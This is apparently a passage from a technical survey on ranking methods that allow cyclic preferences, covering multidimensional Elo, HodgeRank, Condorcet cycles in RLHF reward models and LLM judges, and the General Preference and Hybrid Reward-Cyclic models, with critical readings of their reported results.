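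### Ratings for players that form cycles

Games provide better examples of real cycles. Elo ratings, which originated in chess, are Bradley-Terry scores updated slightly after each match. In rock-paper-scissors, all three choices get the same rating, so Elo gives each side a 50% chance of winning, even when the winner is certain. Balduzzi and colleagues used the Hodge decomposition to separate the part of the results that Elo can represent from the cyclic part, and proposed a rating system that models both.

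Their multidimensional Elo gives each player a rating r and, in the simplest version, two more numbers, a and b. The predicted chance that i beats j is

$$p_{ij} = \sigma\big(r_i - r_j + a_i b_j - b_i a_j\big), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Each player's pair (a, b) can be drawn as an arrow in the plane. The extra term is zero when two players' arrows point the same way and largest when they are at right angles. For rock, paper and scissors, three arrows of length 1.6 spaced 120° apart give each choice a 90% chance of winning against the one it beats. Longer arrows bring that chance closer to 100%.

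Balduzzi and colleagues tried this on eight Go programs, seven versions of AlphaGo and an older program called Zen. Three of them formed a cycle:

| Match | Observed win rate | Elo | Multidimensional Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo with value network beats AlphaGo with policy network | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| AlphaGo with policy network beats Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen beats AlphaGo with value network | 60% | 42% | 55% |

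Elo picked the wrong favourite in two of the three matches. Over all eight programs, the extended system reduced the typical error in a predicted win rate from about 11 percentage points to 5. These errors measure fit to the observed win rates, not accuracy on new matches. The extended system was bound to fit better because it has 16 extra numbers to describe 28 pairs. Predicting held-out matches would show how much of the improvement is real.

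The same paper points out another weakness of average-based ratings, which HodgeRank shares. If a second copy of scissors joins the game, rock gains an extra win and paper an extra loss, so rock comes first although nothing about the game has changed. Balduzzi and colleagues' remedy, Nash averaging, rates players against a mixture of opponents taken from a game-theoretic equilibrium. The two copies of scissors share the weight that one had before, so rock, paper and scissors remain equally rated. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) still lists this resistance to copies and the method's interpretability as its main attractions.

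### Accuracy and computing cost

The broadest recent comparison found no gain in accuracy from HodgeRank. In *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*, Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026) applied 72 ranking methods to 20 language models, each of which attempted 120 competition maths problems 80 times. They used the models' average accuracy over all attempts as the reference ranking. With all the data, HodgeRank on win rates gave exactly this order. So did Rank Centrality, which ranks items by a random walk that tends to move from losers to winners, and a version of Bradley-Terry that allows ties. The table gives each method's Kendall correlation with the reference when it used only one attempt per problem.

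| Method | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Average accuracy, Borda count or Rank Centrality | 0.865 |
| HodgeRank on win rates | 0.862 |
| HodgeRank on log-odds | 0.860 |
| Bradley-Terry with ties (Rao-Kupper) | 0.860 |
| Bradley-Terry-Luce | 0.806 |

Elo was less stable than HodgeRank. After a single attempt, the ranking from one version of Elo had a correlation of 0.807 with its own final ranking, compared with 0.862 for HodgeRank.

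HodgeRank's perfect agreement on the full data was inevitable. One model beats another on a problem when only it answers correctly, so its wins minus its losses equal the difference between the two models' numbers of correct answers. Because these margins are differences of scores, they contain no cycles, and least squares returns the average accuracies. The small gap in the table probably comes from rounding errors that break exact ties. A benchmark like this can't measure how useful HodgeRank is for human preferences, where cycles are possible and most pairs are missing. That would require testing how well each method predicts judgements held out from the fitting.

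A Bradley-Terry ranking can differ from a ranking by average accuracy, however much data there is. In an example from Hariri and colleagues, X answers six of eight questions correctly, Y five and Z two. X beats Y on three questions and loses on two, but Bradley-Terry ranks Y first because Z beats X twice and never beats Y. HodgeRank on win rates ranks X first. The choice between the two methods depends on whether the user cares more about overall accuracy or head-to-head odds.

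HodgeRank's scores take little computation. A direct solution for n items takes on the order of n³ steps. When most pairs are missing, an iterative solver such as LSQR uses only the pairs that have been compared, so 10,000 items with 20 opponents each involve 100,000 pairs instead of 50 million. The number of passes through the data depends on how well the comparisons connect the items. Subtracting the fitted score differences from the margins then gives the whole cyclic part with almost no extra computation. Separating curl from harmonic cycles takes much more, because it involves triangles of compared items, and 1,000 fully compared items form 166 million of them. In the worst case, the number of steps in the direct method grows as n⁹. Complete data doesn't need this separation, because every cycle is curl.

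## Do preference models that allow cycles align language models better?

HodgeRank measures the part of a set of comparisons that scores can't explain. The usual way of training a language model on human preferences, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), doesn't model that part. Developers show people two responses to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. They then train a reward model, usually a language model with an extra output, to give each response y a single number r(y), which serves as its Bradley-Terry score. They use these rewards to train the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for departing too far from its original behaviour.

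A reward model that gives each response a single score can only rank the responses, so it can't represent a cycle, just as Elo ratings can't represent rock-paper-scissors. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, by two to one each time. The reward model can do no better than predict 50% for every pair. Its average log loss is 0.693, compared with 0.637 for a model that correctly predicts two-thirds each time.

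### The Condorcet argument

A cycle like this can arise even when each person's preferences are consistent. Suppose a third of people rank the responses A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. This is called the Condorcet paradox.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, use the paradox to argue against reward models. They require only that a reward model give the higher score to whichever response the majority prefers, not that it predict the size of the majority. They prove that, if no pair is tied, such a reward model exists exactly when the majority preferences contain no cycle. Without a cycle, the majority preferences put all the responses in a single order, and a response's position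 in that order can serve as its score. It is enough to check for cycles of three, because any longer cycle contains one. For example, suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle, and if A beats C, then A, C and D do.

Their second result is that cycles become almost certain as the number of responses n grows. They assume that each of at least three labelers draws a ranking from the Luce model, which gives every response a positive weight. A labeler picks a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then a second choice from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. If the weights stay within fixed limits, the probability of a cycle in the panel's majority preferences is at least

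$$1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n}$$

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants that depend on the limits and the number of labelers.

A short calculation with three equally weighted labelers shows why. They can rank three responses in 216 ways, and 12 of these produce a cycle, so the chance is 5.6%. Thirty responses can be split into ten triples that share no responses and are therefore independent, so the chance of at least one cycle is at least 1 − (17/18)^10, or 44%. For 300 responses it is at least 99.7%. But the expected share of triples that form a cycle is 5.6% however many responses there are, so finding at least one cycle among the 4,455,100 triples in a set of 300 responses doesn't mean that cycles are common.

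A more serious weakness is that these cycles come from sampling error. Under the Luce model, a randomly chosen labeler prefers response i to response j with probability λᵢ/(λᵢ + λⱼ), where λ is the weight. This is the Bradley-Terry model with r = log λ, so a reward model could describe the whole population perfectly. The cycles arise because a small panel sometimes has a different majority from the population. If 60% of people prefer A to B, a panel of three will favour B 35% of the time, but a panel of 101 will do so only about 2% of the time, so recruiting more labelers would reduce the problem. As more responses are added within fixed limits on the weights, more pairs are nearly tied, and a small panel gets some of them wrong. Reversing two nearly tied responses does little harm, but the theorem treats a majority of 50.1% the same as one of 90%.

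Liu and colleagues make one calculation about whole populations. They randomly generated mixtures of the six possible rankings of three responses, and about 6% of the mixtures produced a cycle. Real opinions aren't random mixtures, so the true rate has to be measured from data.

### How often language-model judges produce cycles

Researchers seem to have published few counts of cycles in human comparisons of model responses. Liu and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Kurrild-Klitgaard as evidence that human preferences can be cyclic, but that study predates language models. There is much more data on language models acting as judges, because it is easy to ask them about every pair of responses.

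Pokharel and colleagues asked three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to compare pairs of households seeking housing and pairs of patients arriving at an emergency department. The coefficients of consistency were between 0.79 and 0.93, so about 2–5% of triads were circular, compared with 25% for coin flips. The share of circular triads stayed flat as the number of cases grew. Pokharel and colleagues conclude that the models' errors don't behave like Bradley-Terry noise, because with equally spaced scores the share should fall as cases are added. But they varied the number of cases by drawing random subsets of the same set. On average, a random subset has the same share of circular triads as the full set, whatever produced them, so the flat rate can't distinguish noise from real cycles.

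Some of the more alarming figures count whole sets of responses instead of triads. In *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o compare ten responses to each question and found at least one cycle for 64% of coding questions and 38% of maths questions. Ten responses form 120 triads, so if each affected coding question had a single circular triad, only about 0.5% of triads would be circular. Several of the ten programs may also have been equally good, in which case the judge would have chosen between them almost at random. GPT-4o is now an old model, so these rates may not apply to current judges.

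In *Close and Sort*, Liu, Chen and Yan (2026) used published scores from ten language-model judges. They sorted 63 systems into nine groups of seven with similar ability, and compared the systems in each group over blocks of five questions. Of the 3,600 combinations of judge, group and block, 34.7% contained a cycle. The rate ranged from 22.25% to 40.75% across the nine groups. If coin flips decided every comparison, 99.8% of the combinations would contain a cycle.

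The judge in that study gave each response a number, so its scores on any one question ranked the seven systems, apart from ties, and could not form a cycle. Cycles could appear only when the wins were added up over five questions. This is Condorcet's paradox again, with questions in place of voters. The cycles may arise because different systems are better at different kinds of question, or because five questions are too few. Pooling all 200 questions for each judge would show how many of the cycles remain.

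### Do the cycles come back?

A real cycle should reappear when the same judge compares the same responses again or sees the question reworded. Finding a similar rate of cycles in each run is not enough to show this. In Pokharel and colleagues' study, Llama's consistency when ranking homeless young people was 0.918 in one run and 0.916 in the next, but a constant level of noise would also produce similar rates, with different cycles each time.

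In *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, Huang, Sun and Yang (2026) tested 20 language models on 80 questions, each in its original form and four paraphrases. A judge compared every pair of models on every version. For each of eight subjects, the team kept the 25 of 50 versions that produced the fewest short cycles and ranked the models using random samples of 20. They measured how far each ranking was from a leaderboard based on human votes, on a scale from 0 (same order) to 1 (reverse order).

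| Method | GPT-5 as judge | Prometheus as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the least cyclic versions | 0.056 | 0.070 |
| Count wins, without filtering | 0.065 | 0.074 |
| Fit Bradley-Terry, without filtering | 0.068 | 0.083 |

Filtering helped on average, though not in every subject. But the leaderboard is a single order, so this test couldn't reward a method for keeping a real cycle. The study also doesn't measure how many cycles disappear when the wording changes.

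Its test on held-out comparisons is more informative. For each pair of models, the team predicted the results from Bradley-Terry scores and, separately, from that pair's win rate in the rest of the data. The win rates can represent any cycle. Even without filtering, the Bradley-Terry scores predicted slightly better, by 0.001 in average log loss for GPT-5 and 0.003 for Prometheus. If strong cycles had persisted from question to question, the win rates should have done better. Weak cycles could still exist, because each win rate is a noisy estimate from a limited number of comparisons.

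### A score that can go round in circles

The General Preference Model (GPM), proposed by Zhang and colleagues, replaces the single reward with a list of numbers v(y) for each response. It scores a pair as

$$s(y, y') = v(y)^{\top} W\, v(y'), \qquad W^{\top} = -W$$

and treats the result as the log-odds that y beats y'. The condition on W, called skew symmetry, ensures that swapping the two responses reverses the sign of the score. In the smallest version, each response has two numbers, which form an arrow, and the score is the extra term from Balduzzi and colleagues' multidimensional Elo. Here, however, a network computes the arrows from the text, so the model can also score responses it hasn't seen before. The network has to process each response only once, whereas a model that reads two responses together has to process every pair.

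The two-number version can't represent a cycle together with a response that beats everything in it, because the cycle's arrows must spread all the way round the circle and any arrow beats only those in the half-circle ahead of it. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that four numbers are enough for at least some cycles. It also claims that, however many numbers are used, some cycle can't be represented together with a dominant response. But its proof rules out only one way of placing the arrows, and its own four-number example shows how to place the same cycle so that a dominant response is possible.

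Their alternative, the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model (HRC), adds an ordinary reward to the GPM score:

$$s(y, y') = r(y) - r(y') + v(y)^{\top} W\, v(y')$$

A response is then dominant if its reward is high enough. A gate, a set of weights computed from the prompt, controls the strength of the cyclic term.

Huang and colleagues justify the design by citing Balduzzi and colleagues, who showed in 2019 that any skew-symmetric score splits uniquely into a transitive part and a cyclic part, as HodgeRank splits complete data. The cyclic part averages to zero for every response.

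In one trained HRC, the cyclic term also contributed to the ranking. The term averages to zero only if the arrows do, but these arrows, each of length 1, averaged about (0.13, −0.51).

A cyclic term can also be useful when nobody's preferences are circular. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, each 90% of the time. Bradley-Terry scores that fit the first two results predict 98.8% for the third. A cyclic term can correct this error, so a better fit doesn't prove that preferences are cyclic. For example, Liu, Chen and Yan used the two-number score to approximate tables of log-odds from real judges. It captured 84% of the energy in the tables that contained cycles, but only 103 of those 1,249 tables were still cyclic after the approximation, so most of the cycles depended on the small remainder it left out.

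### Where the gain on RewardBench 2 comes from

Huang and colleagues first tested HRC on artificial cycles. They took responses already rated on several qualities, such as honesty and helpfulness, and compared each pair on a different quality so that three responses formed a cycle. They then added a fourth response that beat the other three. HRC learned these preferences faster and more accurately than the four-number GPM, while the two-number GPM failed to learn the cycle.

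To test the models on ordinary data, they trained them all on the same set of about 80,000 comparisons and evaluated them on RewardBench 2, where a reward model must pick the best of four responses. The table gives average scores for models built on two small language models.

| Preference model | Numbers per response | Gemma-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 1 | 55.93 | 70.10 |
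| GPM | 2 | 55.32 | 70.08 |
| GPM | 4 | 56.40 | 69.69 |
| HRC | 2 + 1 | 57.63 | 70.95 |
| HRC | 4 + 1 | 57.12 | 70.67 |

The headline gain of 1.23 points is the smaller HRC's lead over the four-number GPM on Gemma. This GPM is a reasonable control for capacity because it uses one more number per response than the smaller HRC. If its vectors could have any length, it could reproduce this HRC exactly by using two of its numbers for the reward. The gain therefore doesn't come from extra outputs, although building in a separate reward may make training easier.

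Bradley-Terry is a less well-matched baseline because it has only one output and no gate. On Gemma, replacing HRC's gate with a fixed weight lowered its score to 56.49, barely above that of the four-number GPM. On Llama, the study's best score, 71.25, came from a larger HRC whose arrows could vary in length. These are single scores without error bars, and changing design details shifts them by about as much as the gain. A better control would replace the cyclic term with a second ordinary reward, controlled by the same kind of gate. If that did as well, the ability to represent cycles wouldn't be responsible for the gain.

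One of the benchmark's six categories, Ties, tests whether a model can accept several equally valid answers without ranking a wrong one above them. Huang and colleagues emphasise HRC's results on Ties, but the category contributes only 0.33 points of the 1.23-point gain. Most of the gain comes from Factuality and Focus, while HRC did worse in mathematics. If Ties has 102 questions, which would be consistent with the scores, HRC's lead over the four-number GPM in this category was two questions on Gemma and one on Llama. An ordinary reward model can also represent a tie, unlike a cycle, by giving the answers equal scores.

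### Does the cyclic term help to train a language model?

Huang and colleagues then used the preference models to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in three rounds of self-play. In each round, the language model generates five responses to every prompt, the preference model compares them, and training makes the winners more likely. In their full method, the balance between the reward and the cyclic term changes from round to round. The table shows win rates after the third round. AlpacaEval 2.0 corrects for response length, and both benchmarks use a language model as the judge.

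| Preference model | AlpacaEval, Gemma-based | AlpacaEval, Llama-based | Arena-Hard, Gemma-based | Arena-Hard, Llama-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 33.13% | 33.13% | 29.9% | 29.9% |
| Bradley-Terry | 40.08% | 40.56% | 40.9% | 43.7% |
| GPM, four numbers | 40.25% | 41.14% | 42.1% | 41.2% |
| HRC, fixed balance | 43.00% | 40.62% | 43.6% | 44.6% |
| HRC, changing balance | 44.75% | 41.90% | 46.8% | 44.7% |

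With Gemma as the base of the preference model, the full method beats Bradley-Terry by 4.7 points on AlpacaEval and 5.9 on Arena-Hard. With the stronger Llama as the base, its leads shrink to 1.3 and 1.0 points, and HRC with a fixed balance ties with Bradley-Terry on AlpacaEval. When the Gemma-based preference models were used to train a larger language model, Gemma-2-9B, the full method reached 52.2% on AlpacaEval and Bradley-Terry reached 48.8%.

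The changing balance makes it hard to credit these gains to cycles. In round t, the training signal is

$$s_t = \left(1+\tfrac{1}{\sqrt t}\right)s_{\text{reward}} + \left(1-\tfrac{1}{\sqrt t}\right)s_{\text{cyclic}}$$

In the first round, this doubles the reward and switches off the cyclic term. By the third round, the reward has a weight of 1.58 and the cyclic term has a weight of 0.42. The system with the best results therefore learned mainly from an ordinary reward.

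The first round also happens to serve as an ablation of the cyclic term. With the Gemma-based models, the doubled reward alone scored 40.3% on AlpacaEval, compared with 39.7% for the complete HRC and 37.4% for Bradley-Terry. On Arena-Hard, the scores were 36.7%, 39.3% and 32.9%, respectively. The reward alone thus produced much of HRC's lead over Bradley-Terry, although adding the cyclic term seems to have helped on Arena-Hard. With the Llama-based model, starting with the cyclic term alone and adding the reward later gave 38.7% on AlpacaEval after three rounds, less than Bradley-Terry.

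Training with the cyclic term may still have improved the reward that HRC learned alongside it. To test this, an experimenter could use HRC's reward alone for all three rounds, and also double the ordinary Bradley-Terry reward on the same schedule. Both benchmarks report win rates against a fixed opponent, but a cycle involves at least three competitors, so neither benchmark can show whether a model handles cycles well.

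### What to do with a cycle

Researchers also disagree about what a language model should do when preferences really are cyclic. Munos and colleagues proposed Nash learning from human feedback in 2024. It treats training as a game between two language models, each trying to produce the response that people prefer:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \text{ beats } \pi')$$

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a strategy that no opponent can beat more than half the time. In the symmetric cycle at the start of this section, that strategy gives each response a third of the time. HRC's self-play training is meant to reach the same kind of solution.

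When the contests are uneven, the equilibrium can favor an alternative that doesn't have the highest average win rate. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time and C beats A 60% of the time. A has the highest average win rate, 65%, so HodgeRank on win rates would rank it first. But the equilibrium chooses C two-thirds of the time, and A and B one-sixth each, because always choosing A would lose to C 60% of the time. Whether that loss matters depends on whether the aim is to please people on average or to avoid losing to any alternative.

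Liu and colleagues argue that the equilibrium protects minority preferences because it mixes several responses unless one beats every other. They prove that such a winner becomes unlikely as the number of responses, n, grows. With three labelers, its probability falls roughly as 1/√n. But this result also assumes the Luce model, so the same objection applies. If one response has the highest weight, a majority of the whole population prefers it to every other, and an equilibrium computed from the whole population would always choose it. In one of their examples, a response that beats its three rivals with 51%, 52% and 53% of the vote gets all the probability, even though 47% to 49% of the vote went to the rival in each comparison.

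The second option is to treat cycles as errors and remove them. Hu, Zhang and colleagues combined the comparisons of three small judges, deleted a low-weight set of comparisons to break every cycle, and picked the response at the top of the resulting order. This method averaged 56.05 over five benchmarks, compared with 54.87 without the deletions and 53.73 for a majority vote. Three of the benchmarks consist of coding or maths problems. If a program either works or doesn't, a judge that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A must have made a mistake, so removing cycles is sensible for such problems but harder to justify for questions of taste.

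Cycles can also be a sign that the data mix different groups or criteria. In Condorcet's example, each third of the population has a consistent order, so three reward models would represent everyone. The artificial cycles used to test HRC came from switching between honesty, helpfulness and other qualities. Keeping the groups or qualities separate retains information that a single cyclic model loses, and it makes developers decide openly how much weight each should have. Huang, Sun and Yang, who filter out cycles, accept that stable differences between tasks could produce some cycles that should be kept.

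Repeated comparisons could help decide between these options. If a cycle disappears when the same people judge the same responses again, it was probably noise. If it persists in the combined data but disappears within each group or criterion, a separate reward model for each group or criterion would be enough. A preference model that allows cycles is most clearly necessary when one group, using one criterion, produces the same cycle every time.

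### How much of this is topology?

Very little of this work needs topology. The GPM score uses linear algebra, since any skew-symmetric table breaks down into two-dimensional rotations. Nash learning is game theory, and the paradox behind the impossibility argument comes from voting theory. The 2019 decomposition overlaps with Hodge theory, but HRC can score any two responses, so there are no missing comparisons to make harmonic cycles possible. Topology could contribute more to the human data used for training, where most pairs of responses are never compared and harmonic cycles can occur.
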